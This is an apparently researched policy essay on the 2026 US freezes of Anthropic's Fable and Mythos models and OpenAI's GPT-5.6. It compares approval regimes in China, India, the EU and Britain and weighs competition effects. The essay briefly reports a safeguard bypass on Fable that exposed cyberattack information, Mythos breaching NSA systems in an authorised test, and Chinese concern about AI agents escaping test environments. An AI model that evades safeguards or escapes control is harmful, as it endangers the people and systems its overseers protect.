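Amazon's researchers were testing Fable when they found a way past its safeguards to information that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and they told Anthropic. Two days after Fable went on sale, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, according to two sources familiar with Amazon cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The officials encouraged him to take it to Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He also said that the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models concerned him, not only Anthropic's.

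Herrera and Nolan date these calls to Thursday 11 June, while The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) says Jassy talked to officials on Friday. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Axios did not name them, so it is unclear whether any were Anthropic's competitors.

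The two sides describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said officials called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not explain the threat. Sacks, writing under his own name, said officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable, and that they imposed the controls reluctantly after he refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Howard Lutnick's letter arrived nearly three hours after the 90 minutes ran out, so the two sides evidently had time to argue before it came.

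Officials had begun to distrust Anthropic before Jassy called. They had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Press accounts identify it as SK Telecom, which says the suspicion has no basis. The Post reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

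Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* took this to mean that the government may have been waiting for an excuse to issue the directive. It also pointed out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post, and a story in which the NSA had already decided is convenient for Amazon. However, a person close to the administration separately told WIRED that several events together had led the White House to lose trust in Anthropic (*The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic also confirmed to Herrera and Nolan that the government had asked it to cut off a telecommunications company. Amazon's report was probably the last in a series of grievances, though without it Fable might well have stayed on sale through June.

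There is no sign that a safety group asked for the directive. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, later complained in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* that things felt "very ad hoc". Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI was closer to approving, at least of the principle, and argued that government should have authority over AI.

Amodei's warnings did not trigger the directive either. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times that Fable would go on sale on 9 June, and that officials had not objected. On 10 June, Amodei published his essay asking for a power to block dangerous models. Officials again did nothing, then acted after other companies called.

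But officials took those calls seriously because of Anthropic's earlier warnings. Anthropic had said repeatedly that models of the Mythos class were too dangerous for the public, and had justified selling Fable by pointing to its safeguards. When Amazon got past those safeguards, it undermined Anthropic's case for the release. Officials would probably have treated the same finding about another model as a routine bug report if its developer had never called it dangerous. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a threat to national security because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. Anthropic had done more than anyone to tell the government where that bar was. Of the seven decisions, this one is the hardest to explain without a developer's warnings.

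### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

On 25 June Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government would approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer, according to a journalist whom Mowshowitz quotes. An anonymous source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. After the general release, the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. Nobody is on record as having lobbied for the limits on access. Altman objected to them at the time but later called the negotiations "a very productive process". He had an incentive to praise the negotiations, since he would soon have to go through them again.

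The GPT-5.6 decision is the best evidence for the view that capabilities moved the government, since OpenAI had no feud with the administration. But officials had just forced a competitor's product off the market for the same kind of ability. Letting GPT-5.6 through would have made the Fable directive look like a vendetta, so officials may have acted as much to seem consistent as to address the danger.

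The August framework had the simplest cause, a deadline in the June order. The Fable affair had also shown officials that they and the companies had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. One source told Axios that having one might have made the export controls unnecessary. Herrera and Nolan cite a Politico report that by 18 June Anthropic and the government were discussing such a method as part of a deal to bring Fable back. The companies that commented on the framework had the clearest chance to influence it. Safety groups had asked for published standards, but the White House withheld the document from them.

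| Decision | Who pushed for it | Who pushed against it | Had safety groups asked for it? | What rests on anonymous sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April request on Mythos | Unnamed officials | Anthropic | No sign of it | The request and its reasons |
| Draft order | Bessent and other security-minded officials | Sacks; parts of the industry | Partly: they wanted testing, often compulsory | The drafting; the leaked text is public |
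| Postponement | Sacks; possibly Musk and Zuckerberg | Officials who wanted it signed | No | The phone calls; Trump gave his own reason publicly |
| Signed order | Wiles, Bessent, Cairncross; several large AI companies | Sacks, who wanted it weaker | Partly, as with the draft | The negotiations |
| Fable directive | The NSA, reportedly; Amazon and others raised the alarm | Anthropic | No, though some wanted a legal power to block models | The calls and the NSA's role; Sacks gave his account publicly |
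| Limits on GPT-5.6 | Unnamed officials | OpenAI | No sign of it | The reason for the request |
| August framework | The June order required it | Nobody on record | Only in a published form | Most of what outsiders know of its drafting |

### Capability and warning together

Mythos and Anthropic's description of it both played a part in nearly all of these decisions, so evidence that officials were reacting to the model is usually also evidence that they were reacting to the company. Telling these reactions apart requires either tests that did not depend on Anthropic's claims or a capable model whose maker did not issue a warning like Anthropic's.

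Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no model to sell and no reason to favor Anthropic, tested Mythos Preview. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, found "a step up over previous frontier models" in a field that was already improving quickly. In November 2025 the institute had estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend.

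On 11 June Senator Mark Warner relayed the most dramatic American evidence, a remark by General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems*, the journalist who had reported the quotation in The Economist explained after it spread online that this was an authorised test in which the NSA had paired Mythos with other tools. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the result was due to the model. But if Warner repeated the remark accurately, the head of the agency that decides which models are covered had seen a test result more alarming than any written warning about AI.

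Officials depended on Anthropic's word about Mythos mainly in April, since NSA staff were testing the model by the start of May. But the government tests were not entirely independent of advocacy either, because safety researchers had pressed for better evaluations of dangerous capabilities since 2023. Their efforts may have helped governments see what Mythos could do, even where nobody listened to their warnings.

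GPT-5.5, which officials left on general sale, is the closest example of a capable model without a prominent warning. Sceptics pointed out that it matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026).

Other differences complicate the comparison. OpenAI did limit one version, GPT-5.5 Cyber, to selected companies and agencies, according to CSIS, and benchmarks may miss whatever made Mythos unusual. The administration was also already fighting Anthropic over its Pentagon contract. Still, officials probably treated the two companies differently partly because the companies talked about their models differently, though by late June this no longer protected OpenAI.

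### If Anthropic had released Mythos quietly

If Anthropic had put Mythos on sale in April as an ordinary upgrade, with a brief note about its better coding, Washington would have done little at first, judging by the response to GPT-5.5. Bessent would have had no reason to call in the banks that month. Anyone could have bought the model, so the White House would have had no list of partners to object to. Britain's institute would still have reported a jump in capability, but only some officials would have read the report. An executive order by early June seems unlikely under those conditions.

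But the software would have been just as vulnerable. One flaw that Mythos found in the OpenBSD operating system had gone unnoticed for 27 years, according to The Next Web (2026). Criminals and foreign intelligence services would have had the model on the same day as the people who maintain such software. Within months, somebody would probably have used it in an attack serious enough to alarm the White House. Officials would then have been responding to actual damage, and Project Glasswing would not have started the repairs. Frazier and Rozenshtein expected the government to overreach in that situation.

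Anthropic could also have restricted Mythos as it did and briefed the NSA and the banks in private, without ever telling the public that the model was too dangerous to release. Bessent would still have known as much as he did. The April request would probably have come anyway, because it grew out of a dispute over who should have the model, which had little to do with public alarm. The draft order might have taken longer, with less press coverage and less pressure from Trump's supporters. Events in June would have differed most, because Jassy would have been reporting a flaw in a product that Anthropic had never publicly described as a weapon in the wrong hands.

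It is harder to judge what would have happened without safety groups than without the announcement. Anthropic tested Mythos and held it back partly because its leaders had shared the safety movement's fears since before the company existed. A company without that history might have released the model quietly. The movement therefore influenced a developer, years before any official in the Trump White House had a decision to make, which is different from frightening the government, as critics say safety groups did.

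Anthropic's warnings probably brought the government's response forward and made the company its first target. Without them, the response might have come only slightly later, because by late June, eleven weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, OpenAI had GPT-5.6, which officials considered comparable. But without Mythos as a comparison, officials might have let GPT-5.6 go on sale, as they had GPT-5.5, and acted only after an attack.

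## What drove approval and testing rules in China, India, the EU and Britain

It is impossible to observe how 2026 would have gone without the safety movement, but other governments faced the same technology, and some listened to safety advocates much more than others. If advocacy produced government approval, approval would be required where advocates are strong and nowhere else, but China and Britain don't fit that pattern. China has required something close to approval since 2023, although advocates had little presence there, while Britain's government took up their warnings that same year and has never required approval.

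### How filing became approval in China

The first AI rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, required companies to register some algorithms but not to obtain a licence. The rules took effect in March 2022 and covered recommendation algorithms, which choose the news, posts and products that an app shows each user. A company whose algorithm could sway public opinion had to enter basic information in a registry within ten working days of starting the service. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, explains that Chinese authorities keep registries of everything from construction projects to published books, and that these are explicitly not licensing systems.

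The generative AI rules that followed in August 2023 kept the filing procedure. Article 17 requires providers of services that could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. The rules don't cover research or internal tools (Hogue-Spears, 2026, *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*). The text did not require a licence, but officials began to withhold acceptance of a filing until they were satisfied with the model. According to Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, some companies waited several months for an answer, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses.

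Scholars have disagreed about what to call this. Sheehan compared it to licensing, while the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many firms only had to register their assessments with a local CAC office. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, largely resolves the dispute. In the spring of 2024, Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process, and found that it involved two procedures. The original algorithm filing is mostly a formality. Public-facing generative models then go through a second filing, for which the company submits its self-assessment, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. The company also provides accounts so that officials, or agencies working for them, can test the model before launch. If they dislike the results, the company adjusts the model and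 they test it again.

One of the lawyers remarked that a company cannot really fail this process, because it can always change the model and try again. But it may have to keep trying for a long time, and the CAC publishes only successful filings. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* shows 190 of these by August 2024 and 302 by the end of that year. A Chinese news outlet estimated in May 2024 that about 45% of the country's 305 models had registered, but the refusal rate can't be calculated from this, because universities and institutes had built 60 of the models and may never have applied.

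By 2024, China required approval for public chatbots, though its rules still described the process as filing. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026), by an analyst at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, used this history to warn the White House that a light requirement can become a veto. It recommended voluntary testing by CAISI instead. The warning is sound, but the remedy looks doubtful after the officially voluntary limits on GPT-5.6.

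### What the Chinese tests measure

A Chinese draft technical standard from October 2023 required that objectionable material make up less than 4% of each training dataset and that more than 90% of a model's answers to sensitive questions be acceptable. The questions covered topics including discrimination and inciting people to subvert state power. The draft also limited how many sensitive questions a model could refuse, so a company could not pass by making its chatbot avoid all political questions.

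ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* counts 31 risks in the standard and says its focus is content security, which largely means censorship. Developers run the required tests themselves before officials run their own. CSET, an American research centre, translated the final version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, and doubts in its introduction that officials can enforce the strictest parts in such a competitive industry.

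These measurements have little to do with what alarmed Washington about Mythos. A model could give acceptable answers about the Communist Party and still be very good at hacking into banks. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment drew a similar contrast in The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) between California's law, which makes companies plan for a system that escapes human control or causes mass deaths, and China's rules, which focus on information and data protection.

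Official attention to catastrophic risk has grown since then. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* describes a May 2026 policy that names "operational loss of control" as a danger of AI agents and requires developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. A mandatory national standard for agents is being drafted, and in September a senior CAC official called for vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. After a meeting of China's cabinet on 29 June, Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) concluded that Beijing was preparing to "gate model releases". Hogue-Spears argues that it could do so by adding capability tests to the existing filing, which would require new technical standards but no new legal theory.

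China has also proposed a rule, in a draft of 16 October 2026, that would require companies to get a licence before exporting the core technology of certain large frontier models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists three criteria, any one of which would be enough: 10^26 operations of training compute, two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's top ten models on some measure. The compute threshold, which Western safety specialists helped to popularise, is the same as the one in Biden's 2023 order, and the commerce ministry said it had referred to international practice. No released Chinese model was thought to have crossed that threshold by late October.

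The ministry's spokesperson said the controls would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). ChinaTalk's analysts think the controls on frontier models mainly protect intellectual property. The borrowed number is therefore weak evidence about whether Beijing shares the fears of the people who first proposed it.

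### Who pushed for China's rules

The party's first concern was who decides what people read. In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told a magazine that his news app Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief because its algorithm matched readers with what interested them. The *People's Daily* answered within days that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. Until then the party had always been able to hold a person responsible for giving a story prominence. In 2018 the CAC made app stores remove Toutiao for three weeks, and the rules on recommendation algorithms grew out of this campaign.

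People outside the government did influence the details. In 2020 a magazine exposé, built on years of work by labour sociologists, described delivery drivers running red lights to meet deadlines set by algorithms. It caused a public outcry, and within a year the CAC's draft rules included protections for such workers. Advisers who helped draft the rules told Sheehan that the article was the reason. Tencent, one of the country's largest technology companies, seems to have influenced the next set of rules, on deepfakes. It published a report promoting "deep synthesis" as a less sinister term. Regulators adopted both the term and the report's much broader definition, so Tencent may have helped bring more of its own products under the rules.

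Advocacy can therefore affect Chinese regulation, but none of these advocates was campaigning about catastrophe. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes frontier safety research as a relatively new field in China. The country's self-described counterpart to the Western safety institutes began work in February 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), eighteen months after the rules on generative AI took effect. Regulators did not have a frightened public to satisfy either. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites a Stanford report in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents thought AI would do more good than harm, compared with less than 45% of Americans.

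Safety specialists may have had more influence on the recent concern about loss of control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that a new AI safety group at the national standards body held its first meeting in March 2026. The group's chair, Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". If China does begin testing models for dangerous capabilities, people like Zhou could reasonably claim some of the credit for that, but not for the approval regime that already existed.

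### India's advisory of March 2024

On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The advisory also told platforms to guard against bias (Nachiappan, 2024, *India's Nimble AI Approach*). India dropped the permission provision within two weeks.

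The decision came just after a political embarrassment. In late February, Google's Gemini chatbot answered a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist by saying that some experts had described his policies that way. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a minister in the department, accused Google of breaking Indian law. A general election was due to start in April. Like Beijing, the government was worried about what chatbots might say about politicians. Safety groups had no visible part in the decision.

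Start-up founders objected at once. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India", according to IPRMENTLAW (2024). IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* records other critics' complaints that the ministry had not defined terms such as "untested". Chandrasekhar said within days that start-ups were exempt. On 15 March a second advisory replaced the first and removed the need for permission, asking platforms to label unreliable models instead. The change was "presumably" due to industry concerns, according to *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) by the law firm AZB & Partners.

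Nachiappan takes the withdrawal as a sign of nimble government. The withdrawal also suggests that the rule had no supporters outside the ministry. In Yandle's terms, it had neither Baptists (moral advocates) nor bootleggers (groups that stood to profit), and nobody fought to keep it when companies complained.

### Duties without consent in the European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models but does not require providers to get approval before releasing them. Since August 2025 every provider has had to document its model, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the European Commission, test the models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any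 model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, has systemic risk.

A developer that meets these duties can release its model without waiting for the Commission to respond. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. After a model's release, it can demand information, fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and order the company to restrict or withdraw the model. That last power resembles what many American advocates wanted in 2026.

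The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, sorted AI by use, so a system for screening job applicants would face strict rules and a general-purpose model would mostly escape them. The Future of Life Institute, which later published the open letter asking for a pause, lobbied for the law to cover general-purpose models and place duties on the companies that built them, because businesses further down the supply chain could not fix the models' faults. In June 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament voted for such duties.

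Companies wanted less regulation. OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that its general-purpose systems were not high-risk in themselves. In May 2023, eight days after Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency, he said in London that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the threat two days later. The episode counts somewhat against the theory that he wanted regulation to keep out competitors, but it also suggests that he may not have supported regulation as a general principle.

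That November France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct in place of binding duties on the models. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, both promising developers, had campaigned against the stricter version. The December compromise kept the binding duties but let companies show compliance through a code of practice. Safety groups got the models covered by the law, and companies avoided anything like a licence, though it is unclear how close the EU ever came to requiring one. The main argument was over whether to have binding duties at all.

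### Voluntary testing in Britain

Britain is the strongest counterexample to the idea that safety advocacy leads to licensing. In April 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth called for a slowdown in the race to build "God-like AI" in a *Financial Times* essay. Two months later the government put him in charge of a new taskforce on frontier models, with £100 million to spend. Its advisers included Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who had become one of the best-known people warning of its dangers, and Paul Christiano, who later joined the US AI Safety Institute.

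In October the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, warned in a speech of the risk that humanity could lose control of AI completely. No American president had gone nearly so far. He also said that Britain would not rush to regulate, because a government could not write sensible laws for something it did not yet understand. The following week he hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park, where leading developers agreed in principle to let governments test their models, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute.

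The government said from the start that the institute was not a regulator. It can test a model only if the developer provides access, and it cannot stop a release, so its authority rests on its expertise and companies' willingness to cooperate. Politico reported in April 2024 that several leading companies had not let it test new models before launch. Later that year, the institute and its American counterpart tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. Now called the AI Security Institute, it is one of the most capable government testers in the world and provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

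Sunak said Britain should learn before it legislated, which matches what Dario Amodei later said about advocates' caution in those years. Britain probably had commercial reasons too. It wanted AI companies to invest there, and a developer refused a British licence could have sold its model elsewhere. The Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies building the most powerful models, but its government repeatedly put off the bill. By the end of 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had supported a campaign by ControlAI for such rules. Britain still has no licensing requirement for AI models, even though a prime minister repeated safety advocates' warnings and people who shared those warnings led a well-funded institute.

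### What five governments can show

The table compares China, India, the EU and Britain with the United States. Nobody has measured the strength of safety advocacy on a common scale, so the third column is a rough judgement based on the history above.

| Government | Approval in practice | Strength of safety advocacy | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes, for public-facing generative AI, since 2023 | Weak when the rules began, growing since | Control of online content; recently also human control of AI |
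| India | Requested for two weeks in March 2024 | No visible role | Unreliable models and bias |
| EU | No; duties on developers, with power to act after release | Moderate; helped bring general-purpose models into the law | Safety, fundamental rights and systemic risk |
| Britain | No; voluntary testing | Strong, with support from ministers | To understand the risks before legislating |
| United States | Yes, case by case, since June 2026 | Well organised, but with little hold on the Trump White House | National security, chiefly cyberattacks |

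These cases show at most that safety advocacy is neither necessary nor sufficient for an approval requirement. China introduced one without such advocacy, while Britain introduced none despite plenty of it. This conclusion depends on treating China's filing system as comparable to the American restrictions. One could reasonably object that political censorship and testing for cyberweapons are alike only in making developers wait before release. If the comparison includes only approval meant to prevent catastrophic misuse, the United States is the only clear example, and a single example cannot establish whether advocacy is necessary.

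The five governments also differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of advocacy. Chinese regulators already had the authority to control what companies publish, and routinely used it. The United States has most of the leading developers within its jurisdiction, while Britain has to rely much more on foreign companies' goodwill. China, India, the EU and Britain all settled on their approaches before Mythos existed, so their choices don't show how a government responds to a model of that kind. The governments also didn't decide independently. The United States set up a counterpart to Britain's institute within months, and China's commerce ministry has now borrowed Biden's compute threshold.

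The comparison does not show how much advocacy contributed in any one country. China built an approval regime without safety groups, but those groups, or Anthropic's warnings, may still have made a difference in Washington.

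## Whether approval favours large developers

Government approval changes how AI companies compete, whoever brought it about. It helps large developers in some ways but not in others. People who suspect large developers of wanting approval usually assume that it helps them, but anyone can check this without knowing the companies' motives.

### How approval affects competition

To prepare for a review, staff have to write documents, run tests and answer officials' questions. This costs roughly the same however much the model will earn, but a large developer can spread the cost over far more sales. That is the usual reason for expecting regulation to favour big companies.

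Delay costs a company whatever the model would have earned during the wait, so the most successful developer loses the most in dollars. The cost of uncertainty is harder to estimate. If nobody knows what the government requires, a developer may have to train a model before learning whether the government will let it sell the model. A company with several products can survive a refusal, but a start-up with one model might not, and its investors will take that into account.

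Some developers also have better access to the regulator. Officials who have dealt with a company for years may trust its test results, take its calls and ask for its comments on draft rules.

Open-weight models raise a separate problem because nobody can recall them after release or restrict them to approved customers. Companies may stop publishing these models if the government requires approval for them, but an exemption would give their developers an advantage over competitors whose closed models have to wait for approval.

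### An illustrative example

In this invented example, one developer earns $30 billion a year and another earns $100 million. Each plans a new model that would add half its yearly revenue over the next 12 months and then become obsolete. Each must spend $10 million on a review and wait 30 days, counted here as one month.

The large developer's model would be the best on the market for four months, until competitors caught up, and would earn 60% of its revenue in that time. The small developer's model would never lead the market and would earn the same amount every month. Competitors would keep working during the delay, so both models would become obsolete on the same date as they would have without it.

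| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $30 billion | $100 million |
| Expected revenue from the new model | $15 billion | $50 million |
| Share of that revenue lost to a 30-day delay | 15% | 8.3% |
| Cost of the delay | $2.25 billion | $4.2 million |
| Cost of the review | $10 million | $10 million |
| Total cost as a share of yearly revenue | 7.5% | 14.2% |
| The same, if a threshold exempts the small developer | 7.5% | 0% |

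As a share of revenue, the review costs the small developer 300 times as much as the large one. The delay costs more, by the same measure, for the large developer, which loses one of its four best months. The small developer still loses a larger share overall, but if the review cost less than about $3.3 million, the large developer would lose more even as a share of revenue.

A threshold that exempts the small developer reverses the result. The large developer still loses 7.5% of its revenue, and its exempt competitor may win some of its customers during the wait. But a company that grows past the threshold takes on the whole burden at once, so it might stay below it or sell itself to a large developer that already has staff to handle reviews. An exemption therefore helps companies that stay small more than those trying to catch up with the leaders.

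Dean Ball argued in his June essay, *What Should Be Done*, that developers recover a significant part of a model's cost in the few months after release, before competition squeezes their margins, so every week of delay hurts them. He gave no figures, but Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months and are considerably cheaper. A 30-day delay would use up about a quarter of that lead. That gap is measured on benchmarks, however, and customers may take longer to switch.

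The large developer's loss also depends on whether its competitors can sell while it waits. If they all had to wait 30 days, the leader would keep its four-month lead and receive the money later. It can also use a finished model internally while it waits, which may speed up work on the next one.

Comparing the review's cost with yearly revenue may exaggerate the small developer's difficulty. According to *Certified Safe*, training a model at the threshold of 10^26 operations cost over $150 million in 2024. A company with $100 million in revenue would need outside investors to pay for that, and a $10 million review would add less than 7% to the cost. But the same report cites a forecast that an equally capable model would cost $1 million to train by 2028. If the regulator still reviewed such models, the review would cost ten times as much as the training.

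### Evidence from drug approval

Medicines offer the longest record of companies needing a government's consent to sell a product. Many studies had found that larger companies got their drugs approved faster, and scholars often assumed that political influence was the reason. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) tested that assumption on 766 new drugs submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 1979 and 2000. It estimated how approval time varied with a company's size, lobbying budget and history of submissions, and with whether other drugs for the same disease were already on sale.

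Two factors unrelated to lobbying explained up to 70% of the advantage. Familiarity, the more important one, explained 30% to 55% by itself. An agency that approves a dangerous drug cannot undo the damage to its reputation, so officials wait until they know enough, and they already know a lot about a company that has submitted many drugs for approval. Carpenter and colleagues argued that familiarity could help even a company with a slightly worse safety record than average. They found no consistent evidence that political clout sped up approval.

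This supports the critics' prediction but not their usual explanation. An honest agency that nobody has lobbied can still favour established companies, because it knows them better. Rules against lobbying and conflicts of interest would therefore leave much of the advantage in place.

The other factor was the order in which drugs arrived. Patients with an untreatable disease press the FDA to approve a treatment, and the pressure eases once they have one. Carpenter, Zucker and colleagues (2010), in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, studied this effect in 1,080 drugs submitted between 1950 and 2006. Later entrants waited longer, and a rise of one standard deviation in the measure of entry order was associated with an extra 3.6 months. The size of the effect depended more on the disease than on the company, which again suggests pressure from patients rather than capture by industry.

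Both studies have gaps that matter for AI. The 2004 study had company data for only 538 drugs. Its method also depends on unapproved drugs being otherwise like approved ones, which Carpenter and colleagues admit is false. The 2010 study covers only drugs that the FDA eventually approved. Neither study counts companies that never applied because approval looked too expensive, the group that critics of licensing worry about most.

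Changes in the rules show more clearly how approval affects entry. Carpenter and colleagues (2004) cited earlier research finding that the stricter drug law of 1962 reduced the industry's productivity, especially at smaller companies. Mulligan (2022) studied a change in the opposite direction. After the United States lowered barriers to making generic drugs in 2017, more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. He estimated that easier entry for generics discourages some innovation, but that the benefits of competition are larger. However, generics are copies of drugs already known to work, so this is weak evidence about companies trying to build the first model of its kind.

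A company that spends less time testing its product also gives the regulator less evidence. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, by Carpenter and Ting, models how this affects the regulator's mistakes. When testing is short, the regulator is more likely to approve bad products from large companies and to reject good ones from small companies. When testing is long, the pattern reverses. AI developers test a model for weeks or months, while drug trials take years, so the short case seems closer to AI. But the theory has no cutoff in weeks between short and long testing.

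The events of June only partly fit the drug evidence. Government testers had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, and a new developer would lack that record. Yet officials treated Anthropic, one of the developers they knew best, the most harshly, because much of what they had learned about it made them distrust it. Being early did not help either. Fable was off the market for 19 days, while OpenAI limited the later GPT-5.6 for 13 days. Two models are too few to show a pattern, and no group like the patients in the drug studies was pressing for either model.

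### Evidence from data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, imposes compliance costs on businesses of nearly every size, so it resembles the example above without the exemption. It does not make companies wait for approval.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, used by more than 27,000 websites. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. These changes had mostly faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising suppliers.

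Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found a larger effect on new products. They examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019 and concluded that the law drove out about a third of them. The number of new apps fell by half. A count of apps doesn't show how many people used them. The study also covers software that one person can write, so it is better evidence about rules that apply to everybody than about rules for the few companies able to train a frontier model.

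### Who saw the August framework, and whom it covers

*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of their conversations. A few smaller companies did attend the August briefing on the framework. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued in September to obtain the framework under freedom-of-information law.

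On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the White House AI framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warns that showing it only to the largest companies could "entrench the use of models created by the largest AI labs". The signatories accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for security reasons.

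How much the secrecy hurts small developers depends on whether the framework applies to them. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the framework, that it covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. These people expected it to affect Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and thought even Meta and SpaceX might fall outside it. If they are right, most of the companies that officials left out have nothing to submit, and the framework works much like the exemption in the example.

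Secrecy can still harm start-ups that hope to reach the frontier, because neither they nor their investors can find out when reviews would begin or what officials would ask for. Developers already covered can at least ask, though Ramkumar's sources said that even they might disagree with the White House about which models were state of the art. Early access also affects competition among customers, since a security company that gets a new model as a trusted partner, weeks before its rivals, has a real advantage.

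Open-weight models are exempt, and The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that this includes Chinese ones. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) says the exemption holds "at least for now". The exemption was a defeat for Dario Amodei, who had asked for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models.

Other large companies had wanted the exemption. Techdirt quotes a press report that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared Anthropic and OpenAI would persuade the White House to impose tighter restrictions, and so secure their lead in the market. Several of these companies make open models or sell hardware to businesses that use them, and their executives built a case for such models in private calls and messages. This is some of the best evidence that companies expected strict approval to entrench the leaders. It also shows that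 large developers have different interests. The exemption suited some of the world's richest companies as well as start-ups that build on free models.

The exemption is harder to defend on safety grounds. Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's Fable model is back* that anyone who has a model's weights can strip out its safeguards. If open models really are only about four months behind, one that matches today's restricted models could appear within months and reach the public without review.

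### Who gained and lost in June and July

Anthropic and OpenAI were the most obvious losers. Each had its newest model off the market or limited to a few customers for two or three weeks of what may have been a four-month lead. Ball also pointed out that the companies were building data centres on the assumption that they could sell worldwide. He thought nobody would spend $100 billion on a data centre to serve a hundred approved customers.

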